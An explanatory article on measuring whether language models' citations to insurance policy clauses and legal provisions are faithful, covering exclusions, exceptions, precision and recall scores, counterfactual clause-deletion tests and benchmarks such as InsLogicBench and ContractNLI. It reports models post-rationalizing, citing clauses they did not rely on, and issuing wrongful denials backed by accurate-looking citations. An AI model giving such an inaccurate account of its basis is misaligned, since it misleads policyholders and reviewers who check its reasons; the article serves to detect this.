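# Citation faithfulness in language models' insurance and legal answers

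## How an insurance policy decides a claim and what a cited clause asserts

An insurance policy is a contract in which a policyholder pays a premium and an insurer promises to pay for certain losses. Whether the insurer owes money for a particular burst pipe or stolen bicycle depends on the policy's wording, which can run to dozens of pages. Policyholders, claims staff and lawyers can now ask a language model, a program that generates text, that question, and the model usually gives a verdict and cites a clause to support it. Models answer questions about contracts and statutes in the same way. Such a citation is faithful if the clause supports the statement it is cited for and the model used the clause to reach its answer.

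Citations are meant to let the reader check an answer by looking up one clause instead of reading eighty pages. For an insurance claim about water damage, it isn't enough to confirm that the cited clause exists and deals with water damage, because many clauses in a policy exist only to cancel other clauses.

### The parts of a policy

CSAA's *Oklahoma Homeowners Policy* (2022), which Oklahoma's insurance regulator publishes, has all the usual parts. Its coverage grants are the clauses in which the insurer promises to pay. For personal property, the form lists sixteen perils, and the twelfth is accidental discharge or overflow of water from plumbing, heating, air conditioning, sprinklers or a household appliance. Definitions set the meaning of the words in those clauses. For instance, a "building" must have at least four walls and a roof, and a tarpaulin does not count as a wall or roof unless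 it is a temporary covering after recent insured damage.

Exclusions take away cover that a grant has given. Under the same twelfth peril, CSAA does not pay for loss from "constant or repeated seepage or leakage" over weeks, months or years. Exceptions give some of that cover back. The seepage exclusion falls away if the leak and the damage were unknown to every insured person and hidden within the walls or ceilings, beneath the floors or above the ceiling of a fully enclosed building. (Here the definition of "building" starts to matter: a leak above an open-sided carport would fail on it.)

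Conditions set duties and procedures. A CSAA policyholder must give prompt notice of a loss, protect the property from further damage and send a sworn proof of loss within 60 days of a request. If the policyholder fails to comply, CSAA has no duty to provide coverage. Other conditions concern only payment. CSAA pays 60 days after it has the proof of loss and an agreement between the two sides, a court judgment or an appraisal has settled the loss.

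Endorsements are add-on documents that amend the main form and can reverse its terms, so someone who reads only the main form can miss an exclusion. PropertyCasualty360's *Winterizing Gone Awry* (2015), a column of reader questions about coverage, reproduces an endorsement that excludes seepage of 14 days or more "whether hidden or not" and takes precedence over every other endorsement on the policy.

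### Why a coverage grant settles nothing by itself

Lawyers and logicians call reasoning defeasible when new information can overturn a conclusion that the earlier information supported. *InsLogicBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on insurance claims, treats policies as defeasible in that a general coverage rule applies only if nothing else in the policy overrides it. An exception to cover can also have its own exception, as in the paper's example of a clause that voids cover if the claimant fails to notify the insurer promptly, unless the insurer already knew by other means.

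Courts have turned this into a procedure. *Wisconsin Supreme Court Overrules Pharmacal and Rejects “Other Property” Requirement* quotes the Wisconsin Supreme Court's three steps from a decision known as *5 Walworth*. A court asks whether the policy makes an initial grant of coverage, then whether any exclusion removes it, then whether an exception to that exclusion reinstates it. The court repeats the last two steps for each exclusion. The Court of Appeals of Wisconsin (2022), quoting an earlier case, said that the failure of one exclusion does not restore coverage that another has removed. If a seepage exclusion does not apply, for example, a mold exclusion can still bar the claim.

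A recent Wisconsin dispute over storm damage to a house went through all of these stages. The insurer, Cincinnati, accepted that the water damage fell within the general grant of coverage, according to the opinion in *Cincinnati Insurance Company v. James Ropicky* (2026). The parties disputed two exclusions, one for construction defects and one for fungi, and whether other policy terms overrode them. The trial court held that both exclusions barred any payment beyond what Cincinnati had already made. The Court of Appeals of Wisconsin (2024) reversed, holding that an exception to the construction-defect exclusion reinstated cover and that an endorsement granting additional coverage made the fungi exclusion inapplicable. The 2026 opinion likewise concluded that the trial court's judgment for the insurer should not stand. An answer that cited only the coverage grant would have been right about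 that undisputed point but would not have addressed the exclusions.

Who has to prove what can also depend on the step. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has described Texas law as follows: the insured must prove coverage, the insurer must prove an exclusion, and the insured must then prove an exception to it. The Texas Supreme Court followed the same order in its *Gilbert* opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. This matters when there is little evidence. If no one can show whether the homeowner knew about a leak, an exception for unknown leaks is of little use to the homeowner, who has to prove that it applies.

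### A six-week leak

Suppose an invented household policy contains these four clauses:

- C1, a coverage grant: the insurer covers damage from the accidental discharge of water from plumbing.
- E1, an exclusion: the insurer does not cover damage from seepage that lasts 14 days or more.
- X1, an exception to E1: the exclusion does not apply if the leak was hidden and unknown to the insured.
- L1, a condition: the insurer pays agreed losses within 60 days.

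Suppose a pipe leaks behind a wall for six weeks, and nobody in the household knows until the damage comes through. C1 grants cover because water escaped by accident from the plumbing. E1 removes that cover because the leak lasted 42 days and the limit is 14. X1 lifts E1 because the leak was both hidden and unknown, so the insurer owes the claim. A full justification needs C1, E1 and X1. These are the governing clauses, meaning the set that experts or formal rules identify as necessary to decide the case. E1 belongs in the set even though X1 lifts it, because without E1 a reader cannot see why it matters that the leak was hidden.

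*Can a Carrier Deny Coverage for Water Damage from Leaking Pipes?* (Boggs) describes a real dispute of this kind. A homeowner knew nothing of a leak behind a wall until stains appeared on the drywall, and the insurer denied the claim under an exclusion for seepage over "weeks, months or years". Real policies also contain the 14-day limit, though its meaning is less clear than it looks. Mondaq (2018) reports a Florida case, *Hicks*, in which the insurer's expert put the leak at five weeks or more and the insurer refused to pay. Insurance Journal (2022) quotes the appeals court's holding that such a clause does not unambiguously exclude loss from leakage over 13 days or less. On that reading, an insurer could owe for the first 13 days of damage even if E1 applied and X1 did not exist. This does not affect the invented case, because X1 overrides E1 entirely.

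X1 has two requirements, and a small factual difference can make either one fail. A Georgia reader asked PropertyCasualty360 (2023) about a leak inside a wall that had damaged baseboards behind a refrigerator. The policy's exception required the damage to be both unknown to the insured and hidden within the walls, ceilings or floors. The reader had not known of the damage, but anyone who moved the refrigerator could have seen it, so the exception did not apply. An answer that cites X1 therefore asserts two facts about the house as well as a rule. If the invented policy included the "whether hidden or not" endorsement, the insurer would probably not pay for the same six-week leak, and C1, E1 and X1 would no longer be all the governing clauses.

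### What can be wrong with a citation

A model might tell the homeowner that the policy covers the leak under "clause C7, hidden water damage" when the policy has no clause C7. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues regard references to nonexistent documents as relatively easy to spot (*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, 2024). In a short policy, a text search is enough to show that a cited clause doesn't exist.

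Citing L1 is a less obvious mistake because the clause is real and concerns losses and payment. But it sets when the insurer pays an agreed loss and has no bearing on whether the insurer must agree, so it does not support the verdict. A cited text supports a statement if the text, read on its own, backs that statement. The same clause can therefore support one statement and not another. L1 would support the sentence "payment is due within 60 days of agreement", and an answer containing that sentence could score a valid citation while citing nothing that supports its verdict. Wallat and colleagues give an example from outside insurance. Asked how long a character in a novel spends in a coma, a system attached several citations to the book's title, which was already in the question, and none to "three months", which was the answer.

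Citing C1 alone gives the verdict support but not sufficiency. This flaw is harder to spot because C1 is relevant and, read on its own, seems to support the correct verdict. But C1 would equally justify paying a homeowner who had watched the wall drip for six weeks and done nothing, and that homeowner has no claim. Cited clauses are sufficient if together they justify the conclusion, including any exclusion or exception that applies. One way to test sufficiency is to change a fact that matters under an omitted clause, such as what the homeowner knew. If the correct verdict changes and nothing in the cited clauses accounts for the change, the citation is incomplete.

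A denial that cites E1 is probably the most damaging case for a policyholder. The clause exists, the quotation is accurate, and the arithmetic is right, since 42 days is more than 14. E1 by itself supports the denial, but the denial is wrong because X1 defeats E1 on these facts. A reviewer who checks only the cited text will miss the error. Human insurers make related mistakes. Insurance Journal describes a Virginia building where a water line fitting burst under the floor and the insurer denied the claim under an exclusion for water below the surface of the ground. CSAA's form has a similar exclusion, but it also has a sentence that makes the exclusion inapplicable when the water comes solely from a plumbing pipe fully enclosed within the building or encased in its slab. That sentence appears under the twelfth peril, several pages before the exclusion.

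Finally, a model may cite C1, E1 and X1, reach the right verdict, and have used none of them. Perhaps it had absorbed many similar policies in training and answered from memory, then picked out the clauses that fitted. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and they illustrate it with the capital of Germany. A model that already knows the answer is Berlin can cite a document stating so without having relied on it, and the output is identical to that of a model that did rely on it. What is missing is dependence: the cited text caused the answer, and the answer would respond if that text changed materially. Reading the answer more closely will not reveal whether it is there. Deleting X1 from the policy and asking again might. E1 would then stand unopposed, so a model that had used X1 should switch to a denial. If it goes on telling the homeowner that the policy covers the leak,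 X1 was decoration. (Changing L1 from 60 days to 90, by contrast, should leave the verdict alone.)

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Their definition thus combines support and dependence. They note that earlier work often used "faithfulness" to mean support alone. Under either usage, a citation can be faithful without being sufficient. If a model reads only C1 and answers that the policy covers the leak, its citation is faithful, but it has not read enough of the policy to establish coverage.

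### Where the citations come from

How a system produces its citations affects which of these failures are likely. In the simplest arrangement, the user or the software puts the whole policy into the prompt (the text the model receives), and the model writes its answer and citations together. This is practical for many policies. The 110 Chinese policies that Liu and colleagues collected averaged about 10,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and all eight models they tested could take in a complete policy with the claim. Because X1 is then in the prompt, an answer that omits it reflects a failure to select or apply the clause. Such failures were common. Models often cited exclusions that the facts had not triggered. Where a claim failed on two separate grounds, models often reached the correct denial but explained it incompletely, and Liu and colleagues think these models had probably found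 one ground and ignored the other. Even with the policy in the prompt, a model can still base its verdict on memory instead of the text.

Other systems first search for passages that seem to match the question, and the model sees only those. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, suits long documents or large collections of them. It is risky with an insurance policy because an exception need not resemble the question it applies to. A search for "pipe leaking behind wall" should find C1 and E1, which mention plumbing and seepage. An exception that reads "this exclusion does not apply if the condition was unknown to the insured" shares almost no words with the query. If the search misses it, the model can use everything it received and still deny the claim on E1, with a citation that has both support and dependence. CSAA prints its hidden-leak exception directly beneath the seepage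 exclusion, so a search that returns whole paragraphs would probably find both. A search is more likely to miss the enclosed-pipe sentence or any endorsement that the insurer stores as a separate file.

Other systems add citations after the model has written its answer, by searching for text that agrees with it. Sometimes the model has seen retrieved documents before it answers, but the citations still come from the later search. Wallat and colleagues describe both versions as unfaithful by design, because the citation does not reflect how the model reached its answer. This is risky in insurance because a policy contains many provisions that support opposite conclusions, and a search for agreement will usually find some whichever answer the model gave. In the invented policy, a search for support for "the policy covers this leak" will find C1, a search for support for "the policy does not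 cover this leak" will find E1, and both are real clauses about escaping water.

When a model writes the citation together with the answer, the answer may depend on the cited text, though Wallat and colleagues stress that this is not guaranteed. Invented clauses are most likely in closed-book answers, which a model gives from memory without being supplied the policy. Early versions of ChatGPT, which worked without retrieval, commonly produced broken links and made-up titles and authors.

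### The duty to give the policy basis for a denial

American law already requires insurers and benefit plans to tie a refusal to the text. The clearest federal rule is 29 CFR 2560.503-1, *Claims procedure*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. When a plan refuses a claim, its administrator must send a notice that the claimant can understand, giving the specific reasons and a "reference to the specific plan provisions on which the determination is based". The rule is based on section 503 of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, which, as the Department of Labor quotes it, requires written notice of the specific reasons for a denial. These provisions cover employee benefit plans, such as group health and disability plans, but not household policies.

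Taken literally, the wording "on which the determination is based" requires the notice to name the provisions that produced the decision. A provision that someone found later to fit the decision would not qualify, even if it supported the decision. The rule also requires plans to have safeguards to verify that their decisions follow the governing plan documents.

For household policies, the duty comes mostly from the states. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators draft common rules, has a model act on unfair claims practices. Claims Journal (2011) reported that most states had adopted the act, and that the practices it prohibits include failing to promptly give "a reasonable and accurate explanation of the basis" for a denial. California's regulation, quoted in the California Department of Insurance's *Guide for Adjusting Property Claims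 in California After a Major Disaster* (2026), is stricter. An insurer that denies a policyholder's own claim must do so in writing and list all its bases for the denial. If the denial rests on a policy provision, condition or exclusion, the letter must refer to it and explain how it applies to the claim.

The same rules apply when an insurer uses a language model. In its model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, the NAIC (2023) wrote that an insurer's actions must not violate the unfair-claims act, whatever methods the insurer used to determine or support them, and that its decisions must not be inaccurate or arbitrary. States insert their own statutes when they issue the bulletin. For example, the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) relies on that state's rules for settling claims. A letter that refused the claim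 for the six-week leak under E1 and explained that 42 days exceeds 14 would include the reference and explanation that California requires, but the insurer would still owe the homeowner the money.

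## Measuring citations against the clauses that govern the claim

To count errors like that wrongful denial across hundreds of claims, a tester needs a list of the governing clauses for each claim and a way to score each answer against that list.

### Precision, recall and F1

Three formulas do most of the work:

- precision = governing clauses that the answer cites ÷ all clauses that the answer cites
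- recall = governing clauses that the answer cites ÷ all governing clauses
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when an answer cites irrelevant clauses, and recall falls when it omits clauses that govern the claim. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

The governing clauses for the leak are C1, E1 and X1. Suppose a model answers "covered" and cites C1 and L1. One of its two citations is governing, so precision is 1/2. It has cited one of the three governing clauses, so recall is 1/3. F1 is then (2 × 1/2 × 1/3) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.40, although the decision is right. Other answers to the same claim would score as follows:

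| Answer | Clauses cited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | C1, E1, X1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Covered | C1, E1, X1, L1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Not covered | C1, E1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Covered | C1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Not covered | E1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Covered | C1, L1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Covered | L1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The wrongful denial that cites C1 and E1 has an F1 score of 0.80, twice the score of the correct answer that cites C1 and L1. F1 weights every governing clause equally, so leaving out X1, which decides this claim, lowers the score no more than leaving out C1, which nobody disputes. The denial would score 1.0 if we measured only precision, as would an answer citing all 80 clauses of an 80-clause policy if we measured only recall.

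Much of the research on citations defines precision and recall differently. In the work that Wallat and colleagues review, citation precision is the average correctness of the citations, and citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that have an accurate citation. By those definitions, the one-sentence answer "the policy covers this leak", with C1 attached, scores 1 on both, because its only statement has a citation and C1, read on its own, supports it. Measured against the governing clauses, its recall is 1/3. A high published recall figure may therefore not show whether a system finds exclusions.

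### Scoring the answer and the citation together

Accuracy ignores the citations and F1 ignores the answer. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, scores both at once. The test uses 238 questions from Taiwan's bar examination, each with a verified answer and a verified governing provision, and every response falls into one of four cells. Applied to the leak, with the requirement that an answer cite all the governing clauses, the cells look like this:

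| | Cites every governing clause | Misses a governing clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | "Covered", citing C1, E1 and X1 | "Covered", citing C1 and L1 |
| **Answer wrong** | "Not covered", citing C1, E1 and X1 | "Not covered", citing E1 |

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two answers in the top row, and a citation score alone may not distinguish the two in the left-hand column. The errors also need different fixes. A model that cites all three clauses and still denies the claim has found the right text but misapplied it, perhaps by assuming the homeowner knew about the leak. A model that denies the claim and cites only E1 may never have seen X1.

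Liao's rule is looser, and counts a response as a hit if it cites the governing provision, whatever else it cites. That is reasonable for an exam question with one governing provision. Applied to the leak, it would move the answer citing C1 and L1 into the top left cell. Even in the exam data, most of every model's hits also cited non-governing provisions, in both civil and criminal law. Liao therefore recommends also reporting precision, and separating responses that cite nothing from those that cite the wrong provision. That separation matters to policyholders because a missing citation is easier to notice than a wrong one.

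Deciding whether two citations match takes some care. Liao's program keeps Article 27 from matching Article 271, and accepts a citation to a specific paragraph when the reference names only the article. An insurance version would need similar rules for an answer that cites "peril 12(b)" when the list has "peril 12". It would also need a strict rule when the exception is in a different subparagraph from the exclusion.

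### Contracts with marked evidence

These scores require someone to mark the governing text. The closest public example for insurance is probably *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), a collection of 607 non-disclosure agreements. Each agreement is tested against the same 17 statements, for instance that the recipient may share some confidential information with its employees. Annotators labeled each pair "entailment" if the contract supports the statement, "contradiction" if it conflicts with it, and "not mentioned" otherwise. For entailment and contradiction, they also marked the evidence in the contract.

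A unit of evidence, or span, is a sentence or a list item within a sentence. The average training contract has about 78 spans. Most supported or contradicted statements have one or two evidence spans, and some have as many as nine. The marked spans must be as short as possible while still making sense on their own, so a list item may need an introductory sentence from much earlier in the contract. Koreeda and Manning found evidence scattered this way in 28% of the pairs they checked for it.

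The agreements also contain the kinds of exceptions and definitions that make insurance policies difficult. A clause may forbid disclosure to anyone "except its employees or partners", which permits disclosure to those people. Among the same pairs, 12% had such an exception inside a single span and 7% had one in a separate span, sometimes pages away. A contract that allows access only to "Representatives" permits sharing with outside advisers only if its definition of that word includes them, so the definition belongs in the evidence.

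ContractNLI still falls short of a claims test in two ways. Its statements concern what a contract provides in general, so the task doesn't require applying a 14-day limit to a 42-day leak. It also provides no evidence for statements labelled "not mentioned", whereas insurers often deny a claim because no coverage grant applies to the loss. The list of governing clauses for such a denial would have to include the grants that the claim fails to meet.

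A system can get more verdicts right than another and still cite evidence less accurately. Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, compared six systems on the dataset, with its evidence hidden until scoring. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 80.8% of verdicts right, the most of any system they had not trained themselves, but its F1 on evidence spans was 0.493. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model that they also had not trained, had the same F1 but got only 74.7% of verdicts right. Google's Gemma-4-31B had the best evidence score, 0.625, and got 78.6% of verdicts right. A simple lookup based only on which of the 17 statements was being judged, without the contract text, got 65.9% right. Because the same statements recur in every contract, a system can get many verdicts right from what such contracts usually provide.

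*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) contains more than 13,000 annotations, produced with dozens of legal experts, that mark passages a contract reviewer should see. It covers up to 41 types of clause. *ContractEval* (2025) explains that when a contract has no clause of a given type, the correct output is empty, so CUAD can catch a model that produces a clause where none exists. Koreeda and Manning built a dataset with verdicts to test what follows from a clause, which CUAD does not test.

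*LegalBench* (2023) turned 38 of CUAD's clause types into yes-or-no questions about a single clause, so models don't have to search for it. *LegalBench-RAG* (2024) tests the search by pairing questions with the exact snippets it should return, drawn from ContractNLI, CUAD, a set of merger agreements and a set of app privacy policies. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) uses that benchmark and scores searches by the character, which penalizes a system for returning a whole page to supply one sentence. On an insurance policy, though, character counts would undervalue short exceptions, because a search that found a long exclusion but missed the one line that lifts it would still have high recall. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) comes closer to scoring answers and retrieval jointly, since each of its questions has both a full answer and a supporting passage, and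 it sorts errors into hallucinations, retrieval failures and reasoning failures.

### Judging whether a clause supports a statement

An answer can cite a clause that is on the list of governing clauses but does not support the claim. For example, it might cite X1 for the sentence "the insurer pays within 60 days" when X1 does not support that sentence. A person or a program therefore has to compare the sentence with the clause.

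The simplest check is whether the quoted words appear in the source. Nayakanti and colleagues first look for an exact match, then ignore differences in spacing and punctuation, then accept a quotation if at least 60% of its content words fall in one continuous stretch of the contract. Every quotation was word for word in 48.7% of the GPT-5.2 answers they scored and 77.5% of the Gemma answers. A quotation can fail the exact match without being invented. Only three or four of the small model's quotations could not be found anywhere, both before and after training, so nearly all its inexact quotations were altered copies of real text.

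Quotation matching doesn't check whether an answer gets a clause's meaning right. A perfect quotation of L1 passes even if the answer uses it as evidence that the policy covers the leak. The looser 60% rule would probably also accept a quotation of X1 that reversed the exception by saying "known to the insured" instead of "unknown", since most of the words would still match.

Entailment classifiers address meaning by judging whether one text implies another. Wallat and colleagues report that research on citations commonly uses them. Their weakness in insurance is that they judge only the text the tester gives them. Given E1 and the sentence "the policy excludes a leak of 42 days", a classifier should find support, because E1 read alone does imply it. The classifier won't consider X1 unless the tester includes it. Short statements are also difficult. If a model attaches its citation to the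 single word "covered", the tester first has to decide whether the full claim is that the policy covers plumbing leaks or that it covers this particular leak.

A language model can be used to grade longer answers. *INSEva* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese insurance benchmark, uses a model to break each answer into at most 20 statements and mark whether the supplied text supports each one. It calls the supported share "faithfulness", a term that here covers only support. A separate completeness score measures how many of the statements in a reference answer also appear in the model's answer. This score could reveal a missing exception, but only if the reference answer includes it.

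Such judges can be too strict about reasoning that combines sources. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested answers to 532 questions on Canadian case law, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge. Gemini counted a claim as supported if at least one item of evidence implied it. Zhao and colleagues examined 25 claims that it had marked unsupported in one set-up and found that about 60% were sound combinations of the retrieved texts and the rest were hallucinations. In another sample of 25, about 42% were valid background or concluding remarks. Two other judge models' verdicts on individual claims correlated with Gemini's at 0.68 and 0.73, so the choice of judge also affects the score.

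In the leak example, the statement "The 14-day exclusion would have barred this claim if the leak had been visible" follows from E1 and X1 together, but not from either alone. A judge that compares statements with one clause at a time would therefore mark down the most useful sentence in the answer.

Human experts can read the clauses together and notice one that the answer leaves out, if they have the whole policy. But checking is slow. Zhao and colleagues' experts took more than an hour per question on average to assess the documents that the systems had retrieved, whereas writing the original answers had taken two to three hours for a batch of eight. The researchers had expected checking to be quicker. An expert who reads only the finished answer also can't tell whether the model used a cited clause to reach the answer or found it afterwards.

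### Testing whether the answer depends on the clause

Under Wallat and colleagues' definition, a citation is faithful only if the model's statement also depends on the cited document. A tester can check whether the document was in the context and judge support by the methods above, but needs an experiment to establish the causal effect. Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract, and offer two conditions that any faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it differently, from other evidence or from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. Their experiment tests the second condition.

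Both conditions apply to the edits already suggested for the leak policy. Deleting X1 should change the verdict, while changing L1 should affect neither the verdict nor the citations. (Taken literally, the condition about irrelevant documents would require adding irrelevant text, such as a clause on stolen bicycles.) The L1 edit is needed as a control, because a model that changes its verdict after any edit would pass the X1 test even if it hadn't relied on X1.

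Deletion does not work for every governing clause, as the correct verdicts for five edits show:

| Edit to the policy | Correct verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete C1 | Not covered | No clause promises to pay |
| Delete X1 | Not covered | Nothing lifts E1 |
| Delete E1 | Covered | Nothing removes the cover in C1 |
| Delete X1 and raise E1's limit to 60 days | Covered | The leak lasted 42 days |
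| Change L1 from 60 days to 90 | Covered | L1 only sets the date of payment |

E1 is a governing clause, but removing it doesn't change the verdict because X1 already lifts E1. A model that still answers "covered" is therefore correct. To find out whether the model's answer depends on E1, a tester has to delete X1 first and then compare the model's answers under a 14-day limit and a 60-day limit.

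*InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark of insurance claims, provides measures for paired tests of this kind. Here *z* and *z′* are the correct judgments before and after an edit, and *ẑ* and *ẑ′* are the model's judgments. P(A | B) is the share of pairs with property A among the pairs that meet condition B.

- sensitivity = P(*ẑ′* ≠ *ẑ* | *z′* ≠ *z*)
- invariance = P(*ẑ′* = *ẑ* | *z′* = *z*)
- pair correctness, changed = P(*ẑ* = *z* and *ẑ′* = *z′* | *z′* ≠ *z*)
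- pair correctness, unchanged = P(*ẑ* = *z* and *ẑ′* = *z′* | *z′* = *z*)

Sensitivity is how often the model's judgment changes when it should, and invariance is how often it stays the same when it should. Pair correctness also requires both judgments to be right. Suppose a model answers "covered" to the original policy and to all five edited versions. Its invariance is 3 out of 3 and its sensitivity is 0 out of 2, so a model can score perfectly on invariance while ignoring the policy. A model that answered "not covered" to the original policy and "covered" after X1 was deleted would count as sensitive, but its pair correctness would be zero because both answers were wrong.

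InsClaimBench changes the facts of a claim but keeps the rules the same. For the leak, a factual edit might have the homeowner notice a stain in the second week, which would defeat X1. This tests whether a model applies a rule properly, but it is weak evidence that the model took the rule from the policy. A model that had learned about hidden-leak exceptions from other household policies could get both versions right without using this one. Deleting X1 from the policy is a better test of where the rule came from, because a model can't infer the deletion from other policies. The edited policy can also be realistic, since some real endorsements exclude long leaks whether hidden or not.

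A model can be right to keep its answer after the tester removes an important clause. Suppose the policy also had an endorsement, H1, that covered hidden water damage despite any seepage exclusion. Without X1, "covered" would still be correct, and a model that switched its citation from X1 to H1 would have responded properly. The tester therefore has to work out the correct answer for each edited policy and check the model's new citations as well as its new answer.

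Wallat and colleagues also allow for the possibility that a model falls back on memory when the text changes. With the original policy, which lacks H1, a model might have used X1 to answer "covered" the first time, then given the same answer from memory after X1 was deleted. The first citation could then have been faithful, but the second answer would have no basis in the contract. So one unchanged answer doesn't prove post-rationalization. It is much better evidence if the model's answers persistently fail to change across many such edits, while the control edits produce the expected results.

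### Where the list of governing clauses is open to dispute

All these scores depend on the reference answers being right. For InsClaimBench, claims experts and language models broke policy terms, insurance law and expert knowledge into rules that are true or false of a given claim. Experts then wrote the logic that turns those judgments into a decision. To check the labels, four claims experts judged about a tenth of the case families without seeing the reference answers, and matched 94% of the rule labels. The experts worked in pairs, and the two members of a pair agreed on about 91% of judgments. Because most labels were "true", a pair would have agreed on roughly half by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82 for one pair and 0.81 for the other.

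That is good agreement, but a language model had written the claim files to make each rule clearly true or false. Real files have gaps and contradictions, so experts would presumably disagree more often. Evaluators also need a procedure for handling disagreement about which clauses matter. For *ACORD* (2025), a dataset for finding clauses to use in drafting contracts, two experienced attorneys and a student rated every clause against each query. A panel of three to six attorneys reviewed large differences, and the final score was the average of the three ratings. An average works for ranking search results but is less useful for deciding whether an insurer must cite an exclusion, where the reasons for the disagreement matter more than the average rating.

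Annotators' qualifications also vary. A computational linguist was the main annotator for ContractNLI, with help from two crowd workers, and paralegals reviewed the 17 statements. CUAD used legal experts throughout, yet *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT* (2024) found annotations that left out text needed for a more accurate answer, possibly because contracts spread related information over many pages. A model that cited the missing text would get a lower precision score because the reference annotations don't include it.

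Some claims have more than one sufficient set of clauses. In the policy with H1, one answer could cite H1 alone and another could cite C1, E1 and X1. If the reference list contained all four, the first answer would have a recall of 1/4 and the second 3/4, although both justify the verdict. The underlying error is to assume that a correct answer must draw on every relevant document, which Zhao and colleagues call the completeness assumption. They had experts review the documents that four systems retrieved for 30 questions, and added the relevant ones to the reference list. A measure of ranking quality rose substantially, so the systems had been penalized for good results under the original list. Recall fell for most systems, probably because the longer list included more documents that they had missed.

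ContractNLI has the same difficulty by design, since Koreeda and Manning marked redundant evidence wherever they found it. In Nayakanti and colleagues' results, the small model's quotations before training produced 844 correct spans and 173 incorrect ones, against 2,404 in the reference. Its recall was 35%, and would have been only 42% if all of those quotations had been right. The shortfall may include both missing evidence and repeated evidence for points the model had already supported. For insurance, a fairer method would be to list each sufficient set separately and score an answer against the one it matches best.

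Citing an exclusion can lower an answer's precision even when the answer correctly says that the exclusion doesn't apply. Suppose the leak policy also excludes mold, and the file records no mold. An answer that cites the mold exclusion and explains that it doesn't apply has followed the courts' procedure of going through the exclusions one by one, but its precision would still drop to 3/4. Putting every untriggered exclusion on the governing list would be worse, because a short and complete answer would then have poor recall. A sensible compromise is to treat such citations as optional and to record what the answer says each clause does. That would distinguish an answer that correctly says the mold exclusion doesn't apply from one that wrongly uses it to deny the claim.

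Ambiguous wording can make the correct verdict uncertain. Deleting X1 is supposed to change the verdict from "covered" to "not covered". But if a court read E1 as the Florida court read the clause in *Hicks*, the insurer would still owe for the first 13 days of damage, and the correct answer would be "partly covered". A test with only two possible verdicts would mark that answer wrong.

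## Insurance benchmarks that check the clauses behind a decision

Older insurance tests for language models are of little use for measuring citation faithfulness because they do not require a model to tie its verdict to a clause. InsQABench, which Ding, Feng and colleagues published in 2025, contains Chinese insurance questions that draw on common knowledge and on documents. Chen and colleagues organized a broader benchmark, INSEva, by business area, task format, difficulty and type of knowledge, and it checks whether longer answers are supported and complete. Liu and colleagues object that INSEva's free-form dialogues still don't require an explicit link between the clauses a model cites and its conclusion. A model could describe a policy accurately without making clear which clause decides the claim.

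### How InsLogicBench builds claims with known answers

Each of the 2,621 items in InsLogicBench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, gives a model a complete policy and a customer's account of a loss. The model must quote the relevant clauses, explain how they apply and say whether the insurer pays. The 110 policies are real Chinese documents covering life, illness, medical costs, accidents, pensions, nursing care and loss of income, but not household or motor insurance. The claims are synthetic because privacy rules restrict access to real claim files.

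Liu and colleagues needed a formal version of each policy to produce claims with known answers. They used a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided a practical argument into six parts. In the leak example, the claim is that the insurer pays, and the data are the facts about the escaping water. The warrant, here C1, is the rule that leads from the data to the claim. Backing supplies definitions, a qualifier limits the claim (to a percentage of the loss, for instance), and a rebuttal defeats it. E1 rebuts the argument for payment, but it is also an argument with its own warrant and its own rebuttal, X1. Liu and colleagues call this the nested Toulmin model.

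The decision then follows from a short formula, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

- D is true if every condition of at least one coverage clause holds.
- R is true if at least one exclusion applies and no exception to it does.
- The insurer pays if D ∧ ¬R is true.

For the six-week leak, C1 makes D true. E1's condition holds, but X1 also holds, so R is false and the insurer pays.

To create a claim, the researchers' program starts with the answer, choosing whether D and R are true. It then assigns "true" or "false" to each underlying condition, and a language model turns those values into a customer's story. A model then judges each condition from the story, and Liu and colleagues kept only stories for which these judgments matched the original values.

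One sample claim concerns a man who swerves to avoid a pedestrian, hits a guardrail and dies after 45 days of hospital treatment. The police find him not at fault, but his vehicle license expired a month before the crash. The reference answer denies the claim and cites the death benefit, the definition of accidental injury and an exclusion for driving without a valid vehicle license. On average, a reference answer cites 3.56 clauses and contains 4.29 points of explanation.

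Three experts with more than five years in underwriting and claims checked 200 items. They found that the policy fully supported the verdict in 94.5% of them, and gave the citations and explanations an average score of 4.67 out of 5. A model that reasons well could lose marks on the remaining 5.5%, which matters a little when comparing models.

### Finding the clauses and deciding the claim

GPT-5.1 found more of the governing clauses than any other model, with a recall of 0.84, but its precision was only 0.40. Its accuracy in deciding claims was 0.78. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy, although it found fewer governing clauses than GPT-5.1. It also cited fewer irrelevant ones. In the results below, "explanation coverage" is the share of the reference answer's explanatory points that also appear in the model's explanation.

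| Model | Decision accuracy | Citation recall | Citation precision | F1 | Explanation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
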